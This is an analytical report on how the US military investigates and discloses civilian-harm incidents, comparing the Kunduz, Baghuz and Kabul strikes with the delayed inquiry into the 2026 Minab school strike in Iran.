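People arguing about the Minab inquiry have often confused these stages. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the investigator submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. On 10 July, *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026) treated the work as complete. Three days later, a defence official told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was "ongoing". Both descriptions could be accurate if the inquiry followed the Army procedure or something like it, because the investigator could have submitted a report that nobody had yet approved.

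An official told CNN that the report was delayed because targeting mistakes going back years needed further investigation. That is consistent with a report returned for more work, or with one a commander had left unsigned, since the 2016 edition of the regulation sets no deadline for approval. In October, Bloomberg reported that the report had been all but finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). "All but finished" doesn't match any stage in the regulation, and it would be more useful to know who the approval authority is and whether that person has signed.

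### What can follow from the findings

An Army investigation can run before, during or after a criminal one, as long as it does not interfere. Investigators who come across a possible crime should therefore coordinate with the criminal investigators, who may need to question the same people first.

Department of Defense Directive 2311.01 requires that possible violations of the law of war be reported up the chain of command. This duty also covers conduct outside an armed conflict that would be a war crime if it occurred in one. Assessors must pass on such information promptly, so commanders should not wait for a final report before acting on it.

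Commanders can use the evidence from an investigation for administrative discipline, such as removing an officer from a post, but they can also take such action without an investigation. The person concerned normally receives written notice, the relevant evidence and at least ten days to reply. An investigator's adverse finding does not establish criminal guilt, because a court-martial has to hear the evidence for itself and apply the criminal standard of proof.

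The approval authority should also carry out the recommendations it accepts, record what it did and forward any recommendations that need a decision from a higher authority. Under the 2023 instruction, commands remove findings about the responsibility of named individuals before passing the lessons to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. This makes it easier to share an account of a faulty procedure without circulating someone's disciplinary record.

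The main legal authority for ex gratia payments is section 1213 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020. Commanders decide whether to offer money and can do so before an assessment or investigation finishes, though they must consider how reliable their information is. A family could receive a payment while lawyers were still reviewing the report. Repairs to buildings are harder to arrange because they usually need a separate legal authority, often one limited to a particular country.

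### Whether a command can investigate itself

Critics object that a commander can order a strike, choose the officer who investigates it, write the questions and decide which findings to accept. This can distort the result even when everyone acts in good faith. An investigator may hesitate to criticise a superior, and a commander may sincerely believe that a flawed decision was reasonable.

The Army's rules partly support the objection. Under the 2016 edition, a likely witness may not appoint the investigator, and an appointing authority with an actual or perceived conflict of interest should pass the matter to the next superior. The regulation gives the example of an investigation that will examine the appointing authority's policies or decisions, which would seem to cover a commander who approved the target.

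But this safeguard gets weaker higher in the chain of command. The commander of CENTCOM answers to the Secretary of Defense, who may have approved the strike or set the policy behind it. The rule on rank causes a similar problem, because an investigator can examine a captain's mistake much more easily than an admiral's.

Mahanty's review partly supports the critics. Investigators interviewed civilians in only one in five cases, even when US forces had many people nearby. Some investigators suspected that soldiers had falsified the first report to hide harm. In a 2013 survey of US personnel in Iraq, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing a civilian.

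These figures show that military investigations can miss things, but not that they do so because the commander appoints the investigator. An officer from another command who relied on the same drone video and never spoke to a witness would probably miss the same bodies under the rubble. Moreover, some of the suspicions about falsified reports came from the military's own investigators.

Defenders of command investigations argue that commanders have the access and expertise to find out what happened and the power to correct it, and some evidence supports this. About 60 per cent of the investigations up to 2014 that Mahanty's team analysed began with an internal report. In 78 per cent of the Afghan cases, investigators confirmed the harm without an interview or a site visit. However, the share was much lower in later air campaigns, and the sample contains only investigations that CENTCOM released.

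In the Mohamed case, a senior commander who reviewed the findings concluded that the company commander should have moved soldiers to get a better view, and that the order to fire had caused "the unnecessary death of an innocent civilian". This was a frank judgement on the conduct of US troops, but it concerned a junior officer's decision, so it is weak evidence of how candid senior commanders would be about a target they had approved themselves.

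McNerney and colleagues found that commands usually treated each investigation as a separate event and shared the results with few people. Even those involved in an incident often never saw the findings. The word "investigation" also carried a stigma, which can discourage people from speaking openly. Commanders may have the power to fix a problem but never tell the next unit that it exists, which weakens the argument based on that power. RAND proposed a standard report on each incident, which would take less effort than a full investigation and preserve the facts needed for learning.

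One remedy for the lack of independence is to appoint an investigator from another command. After Minab, the department gave the inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, according to CNN's sources. The 2025 edition of the Army's regulation also requires specially trained investigators from outside the chain of command for formal complaints of sexual harassment, Task & Purpose reported. A strike that kills dozens of people seems to warrant at least as much independence.

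An outside investigator solves only part of the problem if the report goes back to the command under investigation. In the Minab case, the findings went to CENTCOM, which can change or reject them if it is also the approval authority. The 2016 edition allows a higher commander to withhold approval authority from the officer who ordered an investigation, so the department could separate ordering an investigation from approving its findings without a new law. This is probably the most useful small reform, though it would help less if the higher official had also approved the strike.

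An inspector general is further removed from the command under investigation and can examine the conduct of senior officers, but may not get full access, as happened during the 2026 evaluation of the civilian-harm programme.

A standing independent body could go further by employing people who investigate strikes full-time. That might reduce the wide variation in detail that RAND found between investigations. Congress would have to give the body access to classified target folders and, ideally, the power to compel testimony from contractors. Without such access, it would lack much of the same information that a private research group lacks. It would also depend on commanders to carry out its recommendations, since they control the databases and procedures that would need to change.

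## How findings are released: rules and three earlier cases

After a command approves a report, someone other than the investigating officer decides whether to make it public. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 instruction, commands release findings through public affairs channels. The Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Public Affairs is the sole authority for giving official information to the media, and decides how senior an official must approve its release. A regional commander's authority to publish findings therefore comes from the Secretary's staff.

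### What commands have to publish

Regional commands must publish "unclassified and releasable" information about civilian harm as far as operations allow. This duty covers only information that officials have already decided they can release, so a command that classifies a whole report has very little left that it must publish. To counter this, the instruction requires the civilian harm assessment cell to help review classified material and to request declassification where appropriate.

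Every quarter, each regional command must post a report on its public website that lists new incidents, with a tracking number for each, and the inquiries that are still open. For completed cases, the report should give the date, place and type of operation and the numbers of dead and injured. If the command decides that it did not cause the harm, it should briefly explain why. If a missile hits a bakery in February and neighbours report deaths the next day, the next quarterly report should list the incident, even if it says only that an assessment is pending.

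But the exceptions are broad. In exceptional cases, a commander can leave out an incident, for example if a source gave information in confidence or publicity might seriously impede the inquiry. Commanders may also delay or shorten a report to protect pending investigations, legal proceedings, personal privacy or classified information, or to avoid spreading disinformation. They should consider whether facts that look harmless separately would together reveal a pattern of operations. Political inconvenience is not a listed reason, but the rules on quarterly reports don't require commanders to tell the public which exception they used, so outsiders would struggle to detect an improper reason.

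No US rule appears to set a deadline for publishing a preliminary finding or the final report on a particular strike. The quarterly reporting requirement comes closest, but a command can meet it by repeatedly listing the same inquiry as pending. The annual report to Congress gives only a short entry for each case. The 2016 edition of the Army's regulation also sets no deadline for approving a report, so a command could take as long as it liked to approve and publish one.

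Nothing in the instruction forces commanders to wait for an inquiry to finish before they acknowledge harm in public.

### Freedom of information requests

The instruction gives outsiders no rights they can enforce, but the Freedom of Information Act does. Anyone can use it to request federal records, and an agency normally has 20 working days from the request to decide what it will release, with extra time in unusual circumstances. A requester can sue if the agency misses the deadline or refuses. The deadline covers only the decision, and the agency can take much longer to hand over the records.

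The act has nine exemptions, and five of them matter most for a strike investigation:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, such as the content of an intercepted call that would reveal which telephone was tapped.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. One such law lets the department withhold the names of people in overseas, sensitive or routinely deployable units.
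- Exemption 5 covers certain internal advice, such as a military lawyer's confidential comments on a draft report.
- Exemption 6 covers personal privacy, including the medical details of someone injured in the strike.
- Exemption 7 covers some law-enforcement records, for example where release could interfere with a prosecution.

Agencies must still release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so requesters often receive pages with some passages blacked out. President Obama's 2009 order on classification, which was in force throughout the three cases below, forbade officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment. Requesters can rarely prove that officials broke this rule without seeing the withheld text.

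All three strikes came before the 2023 instruction, so they show what officials released when they had more freedom to choose.

### Kunduz, 2015

At 2:08 a.m. on 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship began firing on a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). US special forces were in the city to help Afghan troops retake it from the Taliban. The attack lasted about half an hour.

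A military spokesman said that day that US forces had fired at "individuals threatening the force" and that the strike might have caused "collateral damage to a nearby medical facility", according to the statement reproduced by the Afghanistan Analysts Network. This wording suggested that stray fire had hit the hospital, when in fact the gunship's crew had aimed at it. Two days later General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, acknowledged that the airstrike had accidentally hit several civilians and offered condolences to the families of the dead. He also corrected the earlier account by saying that Afghan forces, not Americans, had reported coming under fire and asked for help, according to Pellerin (2015), in *Campbell provides updates on Kunduz investigation*. Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, complained in a statement quoted by emptywheel that the US description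 "keeps changing" and now seemed to shift responsibility to the Afghan government. On 6 October Campbell told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the decision had been American and that "a hospital was mistakenly struck", PBS reported.

MSF could challenge the official account so quickly because its staff had been in the building. It had also sent the hospital's coordinates to US and NATO officials four days before the attack. On 5 November, almost three weeks before the US military announced its findings, MSF (2015) published an internal review. The review described a ban on weapons in the hospital, which MSF said all the warring parties had accepted.

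Campbell had first named a brigadier general to lead the US inquiry. He then asked for a team from outside his command, and CENTCOM sent Major General William Hickman with two other generals. According to CENTCOM (2016), the team visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and gathered over 3,000 pages of evidence, much of it classified. Campbell approved the investigation on 21 November and announced the main findings four days later.

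*Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (Campbell, 2015) explains unusually clearly, over five pages, how the errors built on each other. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to answer an emergency call, so the crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. Its communications equipment failed in flight. The crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles from the area, which made their sensors less accurate. When they entered the correct coordinates for the intended target, a building that Afghan troops believed insurgents occupied, the system pointed to an open field. The crew chose the nearest large building that matched the description they had been given.

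The crew and their headquarters still had chances to notice the mistake. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the coordinates pointed to the right building, but the crew continued to rely on the description. One minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not recognize that the coordinates matched a hospital on it. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, but the headquarters did not understand what had happened until after the gunship had stopped firing.

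CENTCOM posted a redacted version of the full report in its freedom of information reading room on 29 April 2016, more than five months after Campbell approved it. The command said reviewers had needed to remove classified information and personal details. They also removed service members' names, partly because some were still in overseas, sensitive or routinely deployable units.

The investigators identified 16 service members, including a general, whose conduct might justify administrative or disciplinary action. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. These measures included reprimands, retraining, suspension and removal from command. Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules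 of engagement. He did not call this a war crime, a label that CENTCOM said was "typically reserved for intentional acts". US forces made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the department approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital.

### Baghuz, 2019

On 18 March 2019, during the battle for the Islamic State's last territory in Syria, a US F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd at Baghuz, followed by at least one 2,000-pound bomb. A secretive special operations unit had requested the strike. The military did not announce that civilians had died, and it left them out of its count of civilian deaths for 2019.

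On 13 November 2021, The New York Times revealed the strike and reported that it had killed about 80 people, 64 of them civilians, mostly women and children. Drone operators at a US base in Qatar had watched in shock as the first bomb fell. An Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, had warned of a possible war crime, but senior officers in Iraq and Florida never reviewed the strike. The military's inquiry was technically still open when the newspaper asked about it.

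CENTCOM then acknowledged and defended the strike. It accepted that the bombs had killed 16 fighters and four civilians, but said it could not determine whether the other 60 dead were civilians, in part because some women and children had taken up arms for the Islamic State. Two days after the article appeared, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin ordered a briefing. He then asked General Michael Garrett, a senior Army commander outside CENTCOM, to review the strike and how the military had handled it.

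The department released an unclassified summary of Garrett's findings on 17 May 2022 and kept the full report secret. Garrett concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and injured 15 civilians. He also concluded that nobody had broken the law of war. He criticised delays and failures in reporting the incident but found no attempt to conceal it, and the department disciplined no one.

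The official number of dead fighters rose from 16 to 52 in six months, while the number of dead civilians stayed at four. Garrett may have had good evidence for the new count, since he could examine classified footage that reporters could not. But the count depends on how he categorized people whose status CENTCOM had been unable to determine, and the summary is too short for anyone else to check those decisions.

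Survivors in Syria were unlikely to be compensated at the time. The department told Congress that it made 71 condolence payments in 2019, all in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to The Intercept (2020). Airwars estimated that coalition operations in Syria killed between 415 and 1,029 civilians in the first half of that year, while the department accepted 21 deaths.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. A suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the airport three days earlier, and officers expected another attack.

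In a statement quoted in TheBlaze's *US says drone strike killed 'multiple suicide bombers'*, CENTCOM's spokesman said the strike had removed "an imminent ISIS-K threat", meaning the local branch of the Islamic State. He also said the command was confident that it had hit the right target, and cited large secondary explosions. About six hours after the strike, CENTCOM acknowledged that civilians might have died. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nevertheless called the strike "righteous". On 13 September the department's press secretary, John Kirby, said the strike had prevented an attack on the airport and that "nothing's changed about that view", according to Good Morning America (2021).

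By then relatives, witnesses and journalists had identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. The New York Times had used video to reconstruct his day. On 17 September General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of CENTCOM, admitted that the strike was a mistake and apologised. He said the military's inquiry had drawn on its own sources and the newspaper's work (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) named the ten dead, seven of whom were children aged two to 16.

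McKenzie said that intelligence had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla. Drone crews had followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours after it stopped at a compound they associated with ISIS-K. They thought the objects that men loaded into it were explosives. Investigators later concluded that the supposed secondary explosion was most likely burning gas from a propane tank behind the car. McKenzie gave reporters a map and a detailed timeline, but described the report itself as "highly classified".

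Austin ordered a second review, which the Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented on 3 November. Said interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no criminal negligence or breach of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias here means the crews read ambiguous behaviour as support for what they already believed. Said left discipline to the commanders responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands*. On 13 December Austin accepted their recommendation to punish nobody.

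The department kept Said's report classified as well, so the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lawyers representing Ahmadi's employer could respond only to a spoken summary. In October 2021, officials offered the family money and help moving to the United States. By May 2023, relatives had resettled in California and received ordinary refugee assistance, but no compensation.

Further details came out through lawsuits. *I am suing CentCom for aerial footage* (Savage, 2021) announced a lawsuit for the drone video, which CENTCOM released in January 2022. In another lawsuit, the command handed over 66 partly redacted pages of its first investigation, which The New York Times published in January 2023. One person involved recalled being told about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been in the courtyard, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched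 Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Within three hours of the strike, analysts had assessed that at least three children were dead, according to Truthout, which quoted the Times.

McKenzie had described an honest mistake that took time to uncover. That may well be true of the decision to fire, but those pages make it less convincing as an account of what officials told the public over the first three weeks. Analysts had already concluded that children were dead when CENTCOM said only that civilian casualties were possible. The pages do not establish that Milley or Kirby had seen the analysts' assessment. It is important to know who had, but the public versions of the two reviews did not include that information.

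### How the three cases compare

Times in the table run from the day of the strike. "Admission" means the first public acknowledgement that US forces had killed civilians or hit the wrong target. For Baghuz, the admission date is the day The New York Times published CENTCOM's response, although the command still called the strike justified.

| Strike | Days to admission | Days to a public report or summary | Form of release | Discipline |
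|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 3 October 2015 | 2 | 53 (summary), 209 (report) | Five-page statement, then the redacted report | Administrative measures, including removal from command |
| Baghuz, 18 March 2019 | 971 | 1,156 | Unclassified summary | None |
| Kabul, 29 August 2021 | 19 | 19 (first investigation), 66 (second review) | Spoken summaries, then 66 redacted pages after a lawsuit | None |

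Kunduz is the only one of the three cases in which the military published a full report, even a redacted one, and the only one in which anybody was disciplined. The discipline should not be attributed to publication, because Campbell had suspended those most closely involved before the public saw any findings. He also concluded that some of them had broken the law, whereas neither Garrett nor Said concluded that anyone had.

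How quickly the military admits killing civilians seems to depend heavily on who else can describe the strike. At Kunduz, an international charity had staff in the building and challenged the military within days. In Kabul, reporters could visit the courtyard and speak to the neighbours. Baghuz was in a war zone that few outsiders could reach, and the site was bulldozed soon after the strike. Three cases can't prove this, and all three became famous because outsiders eventually found out about them, so the table would omit any strike that nobody outside the military documented.

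### What release under legal pressure adds

Lawsuits have also led the military to release more routine records. In March 2017 The New York Times began requesting the military's assessments of civilian deaths in the air war against the Islamic State. Azmat Khan, the journalist who led the work, asked for faster handling, and the government refused. Khan sued in June 2018 with the help of lawyers from a press freedom group. Officials then began releasing records and were still doing so more than three years later, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Reporters Committee FOIA litigation fuels Pulitzer Prize-winning New York Times investigation* (2022).

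The resulting collection, The New York Times' *The Civilian Casualty Files*, contains more than 1,300 reports on strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. With so many files together, it was possible to look for repeated failures in intelligence and decision-making, which no single report could show, however complete. If houses are misidentified in many files, for example, the cause may be a faulty procedure rather than bad luck. According to New America's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), military officials admitted that they had not looked for such patterns themselves.

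Khan and colleagues also visited more than 100 of the sites. Strikes had killed or injured children in 62 per cent of the cases they examined on the ground, while the military's documents, which covered only what assessors had managed to see, recorded child casualties in only 27 per cent. Reporters could not choose sites at random in a war zone, so the higher figure may not hold for the whole air campaign. But the gap is large, and it is consistent with what RAND and the inspector general found about weak assessments.

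According to The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), the military had published only a handful of the assessments and made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, though this is slightly less damning because assessors are not supposed to decide who was at fault. It is harder to excuse that assessors rarely recorded any attempt to find the root cause of a mistake, which left other units little to learn from.

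Airwars used the files to find out what the military had done with the information Airwars had given it. Airwars had supplied details in 70 of the cases, but the coalition took a further step in its review in only seven. In at least 18 cases, officials had closed the file before Airwars replied to them, and Airwars found no evidence that they reopened any. Without the files, Airwars could not have known whether assessors had rejected its evidence or never considered it.

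This route to disclosure is slow and depends on having lawyers. Khan made the first of eight more requests in late 2019, to CENTCOM and the US aid agency. By September 2021 neither had supplied any of the records or claimed an exemption, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Khan v. US Department of Defense*. That lawsuit produced the Kabul pages. Few bereaved families could pursue such a case. A judge can also order the release only of records that exist, so a lawsuit cannot reveal why a strike went wrong if the assessor never asked.

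### When to publish

Officials give four main reasons for delay, of which protecting intelligence sources is the hardest for outsiders to dispute. An adversary who learns that US forces intercepted a conversation might change telephones or kill an informant. Said gave this reason for keeping the Kabul report secret. Yet McKenzie had already told reporters how many drones watched the car and that most of the 60 or so threat reports came from intercepted signals. Savage observed that the government had declassified an unusual amount about the strike. Officials can withhold the real secrets in a report and still explain why people died.

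The Kunduz case also suggests that a military can explain its errors while operations continue. US forces were still fighting in Afghanistan when Campbell described the errors and when CENTCOM published the redacted report. The command kept its revised targeting procedures classified, which seems reasonable because the Taliban could have exploited them and the public did not need them to understand what had gone wrong.

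Fairness to the people under investigation is a stronger argument, at least where individuals are concerned. US military law forbids commanders to put improper pressure on a court-martial, and a general who publicly blames a named captain may make a fair trial harder. Campbell declined to discuss individual cases for this reason, but he described what "the aircrew" and "the headquarters" had done wrong. He did so before commanders had finished deciding on discipline. Referring to people by role doesn't always protect them, because in a small unit colleagues and journalists may be able to identify them from it. Still, fairness is mostly a reason to withhold names and opinions about guilt, and it seldom justifies withholding findings about a faulty map or an outdated list.

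The last reason is that early information is often wrong. All three cases bear this out in some way, but it does not justify what officials did. In Kunduz and Kabul they spoke at once and made confident claims that put the strike in a good light. Evidence that is too uncertain to justify admitting a mistake is also too uncertain to justify calling a strike righteous. On the day of the Kunduz attack, President Obama offered condolences in his *Statement on Civilian Casualties at the Doctors Without Borders Hospital in Kunduz* (2015) and promised to await the inquiry before reaching a definitive judgement. Nothing in his statement had to be corrected later, unlike what the military spokesman said that day.

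False first accounts are also one of the best arguments for early disclosure. For 19 days the US government publicly linked Ahmadi to a terrorist plot while his family mourned ten people. The New York Times later reported that CENTCOM had completed its investigation about a week and a half after the strike, several days before Kirby said nothing had changed. Kirby also said then that CENTCOM had not finished its work, so the report may have been awaiting approval. If so, the government could easily have stopped defending the strike until McKenzie decided what to do with the findings.

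Publishing findings also lets people outside the military correct them. The Kunduz investigators counted 30 deaths, a figure that came mainly from MSF, which later raised it to 42. Hospital staff and relatives are well placed to notice a missing name, but they need to see the official count first.

The claim that publicity leads the military to correct the causes promptly is weaker. Campbell ordered extra training for more than 9,000 people, which they completed in November 2015, well before the full report appeared. The military can fix a procedure in secret, but on RAND's evidence it is worse at passing the lesson on to other commands, which a public report would at least reach.

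The sequence after Kunduz is probably the best available model: an admission within days, an explanation of the causes as soon as a commander has approved the findings, and the redacted report later. Outsiders can't tell whether the final review needed five months. Some of the delay may be unavoidable when thousands of pages contain secrets, but outsiders could judge it more easily if officials had a deadline they could extend only by giving a public reason.

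Even this sequence treated the victims poorly. CENTCOM's commander gave MSF a two-hour spoken briefing the day before the release, but MSF could not read the report until CENTCOM put it online, according to Doctors Without Borders (2016). An advance copy would have revealed no extra secrets, because the report was about to become public.

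## The investigation of the Minab school strike

After the Kunduz hospital strike, the US commander acknowledged civilian deaths within two days. By 15 October 2026, 229 days after the Minab strike, the US government had still not admitted carrying it out, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*. Bloomberg reported that day that advisers to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had told colleagues the public would not see the inquiry's report before the 3 November elections. The report was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and it seems not to have been released by early December. Almost everything publicly known about its findings therefore comes from anonymous officials.

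### The strike and the first two weeks

The US and Israeli air campaign began at 9:45 a.m. Iranian time on Saturday 28 February, according to US officials cited in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Saturday is a school day in Iran. When staff at the school heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began calling parents to come and collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that all schools would close, according to an Associated Press reconstruction (2026).

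The provincial governor said the missiles hit at 10:45. Most of the testimony in Airwars' file on the strike, *USIR260228a* (2026), points to a time nearer 11:20. One mother said the school rang her at 11:08 and her husband arrived at 11:20, just as a missile struck. The later time would help explain why several parents were among the dead. Airwars counts at least two missiles, and a teacher who survived said they landed less than a minute apart. The Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school.

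Satellite images show signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The line runs through the school and the neighbouring military compound. This pattern looks like a planned attack on a series of buildings, and a single stray missile is an unlikely explanation.

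CENTCOM said the next day that it was looking into reports of civilian harm. On 5 March two US officials told Reuters that military investigators had not reached a final conclusion but thought US forces were probably responsible. Two days later President Donald Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". Hegseth, standing beside him, said only that the matter was under investigation, according to ProPublica. On 8 March Bellingcat published its analysis of the Tomahawk video. Trump then suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks too, a claim for which no US official has offered evidence. But he promised the same day to accept whatever the inquiry found.

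On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary finding that US forces had hit the school through a targeting mistake. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) much the same account. This agreement makes it unlikely that one source had simply misunderstood a briefing, but the conclusion was still provisional, about 11 days into the process.

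Secretary Hegseth would not confirm it. At a press conference on 13 March, he announced a higher-level inquiry led by a general from outside CENTCOM, whom the department has not named. Three officials told Reuters, in an article that Airwars reproduces, that this was an administrative investigation under Army Regulation 15-6. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, had ordered it the week before the press conference, after an initial review was completed, and the outside general took over on 12 March.

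As the officer who ordered the investigation, Cooper would normally also approve its findings, even though the investigator came from outside CENTCOM.

### What happened to the report

The general submitted findings in April. Members of Congress described them as an initial version and said CENTCOM had held them since, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. On 30 April Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the "unfortunate situation remains under investigation".

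Cooper appeared before the same committee on 19 May. Asked whether the preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, he replied that its "only outcome" was that somebody had brought the strike to his attention. He had then ordered the fuller investigation, which was "coming to the end". He neither confirmed nor denied the leaked finding. He also said he was committed to full transparency.

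In June, Trump told reporters that the report might come out the next day and added, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to Reader Supported News' *Pentagon*. The same story said the department might classify the findings. An Associated Press article published by WOKV said the report was completed in May, which could be consistent with the April date if the general submitted a first version and then revised it. Later in June, Trump told reporters he had not read the report and again doubted US involvement, saying, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth said only that the department would release it "when the appropriate time is right".

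CNN reported in July that, as of early that month, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the standard review of the intelligence behind a mistaken strike. The same story, carried by Egypt Independent, included an official's explanation that failures going back years had delayed the report. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the lack of a request, because if the failures lay in years of intelligence records, the agency that supplied them was an obvious place to start. The investigating general may have questioned the agency's analysts directly, since The Jerusalem Post mentions interviews with service members involved in the strike. But interviews with the people who planned the strike would not necessarily explain why a database entry had stayed wrong for a decade.

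Bloomberg published the fullest account of the findings on 18 September. Officials told Bloomberg that many small bad decisions had added up to a "cascade of preventable failures", and that Pentagon personnel had known within hours that the United States was responsible. The Associated Press's source said the military knew at once that it had struck near the school but needed time to verify that the school had been hit. By either account, officials knew enough in the first days to make Trump's statement of 7 March very hard to defend.

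By October the open question was when to release the report, and Hegseth's advisers, rather than CENTCOM, were telling colleagues when that would be. They may have had reasons they did not share, but it is hard to see how protecting intelligence sources would require a delay tied to an election date.

### Counting the dead

Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, announced the lowest figure in early April after what he called detailed investigations.

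| Source | Date | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Minab County prosecutor | April | 156, of whom 120 were pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, cited by EconoTimes | September | 157 |
| Airwars | Updated October | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |
| Iranian state media | March | 168 |
| Iranian state media, cited by Egypt Independent | Cited in July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| The Washington Post | March | At least 175 |

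Other reports give figures between these or slightly above them. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 165, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. In July the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) still gave roughly 175.

The early confusion arose because the explosions tore many bodies apart. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 per cent were unidentifiable at first. Families recognised children by a sock or a pencil case, while forensic staff used DNA tests for many of the others. When remains are in this state, it is easy to count one person twice or miss another. Taheri said the revised total replaced an earlier one of 168, and that one pupil, Makan Nasiri, was still missing.

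Journalists could do little to check the numbers. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) notes that foreign media need explicit permission to report in Iran and that the agency could not reach the site. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war. A resident told the Associated Press that families feared retribution if they spoke out.

Some of the higher totals probably come from confusing the number of children killed with the total number of deaths. Iranian officials sometimes gave 168 as the total and sometimes as the number of children. Adding the 14 adults to 168 children gives 182, which may be the origin of "about 180". The figure of 175 is harder to trace. Bellingcat quoted it as a reported toll on 8 March, a month before the prosecutor's revision, and many later accounts seem to have repeated it.

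The two most detailed counts, by the prosecutor, Taheri, and by Airwars, are very close. Taheri's total of 156 consists of 120 pupils, 35 adults and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. Airwars counts 123 children and 34 adults, and the missing adult is probably a bus driver whom its researchers could not name. It is less clear why Airwars has three more children. Its list contains a few pairs of nearly identical names, such as two boys called Amirali and Amir Ali Jadavi, so part of the difference may come from counting the same child twice under different spellings.

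Airwars researchers had earlier found independent sources for 152 of the 156 victims on the prosecutor's list. Iran's government has a motive to exaggerate the toll, and Amnesty International accused it of exploiting the families' suffering for propaganda. But an Iranian official lowered the state's own total, while Iran's footballers went on wearing badges marked "#168" at the World Cup. A toll of 155 to 157 is now much better supported than 168 or 175.

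### The reported chain of errors

The US government has not publicly explained how planners came to select the school. The links below come from different kinds of evidence, and only one includes a fact that the department itself has stated.

| Reported link | Basis |
|---|---|
| A wall separated the school from the military compound by 2016 at the latest | Inferred from satellite imagery |
| In 2019 an analyst noted that the building was a school, or questioned its military label | Reported from unnamed officials |
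| Later reviews left the target database unchanged | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Intelligence systems warned users that the data was old | Reported from unnamed officials |
| CENTCOM officers used the old data to create the target coordinates | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Planners had too little time to compile targets | Reported from unnamed officials |
| The department had cut its civilian-protection staff | Officially stated, but only unnamed and former officials connect the cuts to this strike |
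| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Reported from unnamed officials |

The evidence that a wall separated the school from the compound next to it is the strongest, because anyone can check it. Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) examined about 40 satellite images covering 25 years. In 2013 the school building stood inside the compound of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the Iranian force that answers to the country's supreme leader. Reuters found that a wall divided the two by mid-2015 and that murals were visible from above by 2018. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils and was listed in a local business directory. A planner asked to check could probably have identified the school in minutes with a current satellite image and an internet connection.

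The analyst's note is more damaging, if the reports are accurate, because it means that someone inside the system did check the building. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this never became widely known among the agencies and military staffs involved. Senator Tim Kaine, summarizing the public reporting in a letter, wrote only that the analyst "raised concerns" about whether the building was part of a base (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). An agency that ignored a firm identification would be more clearly at fault than one that failed to follow up a doubt.

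The note reportedly sat in a tool that did not feed into the target database. The Defense Intelligence Agency was also behind schedule in moving from its old database, MIDB, to its new one, MARS, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Asked about these faults, an agency spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thoroughness of its analysts' work.

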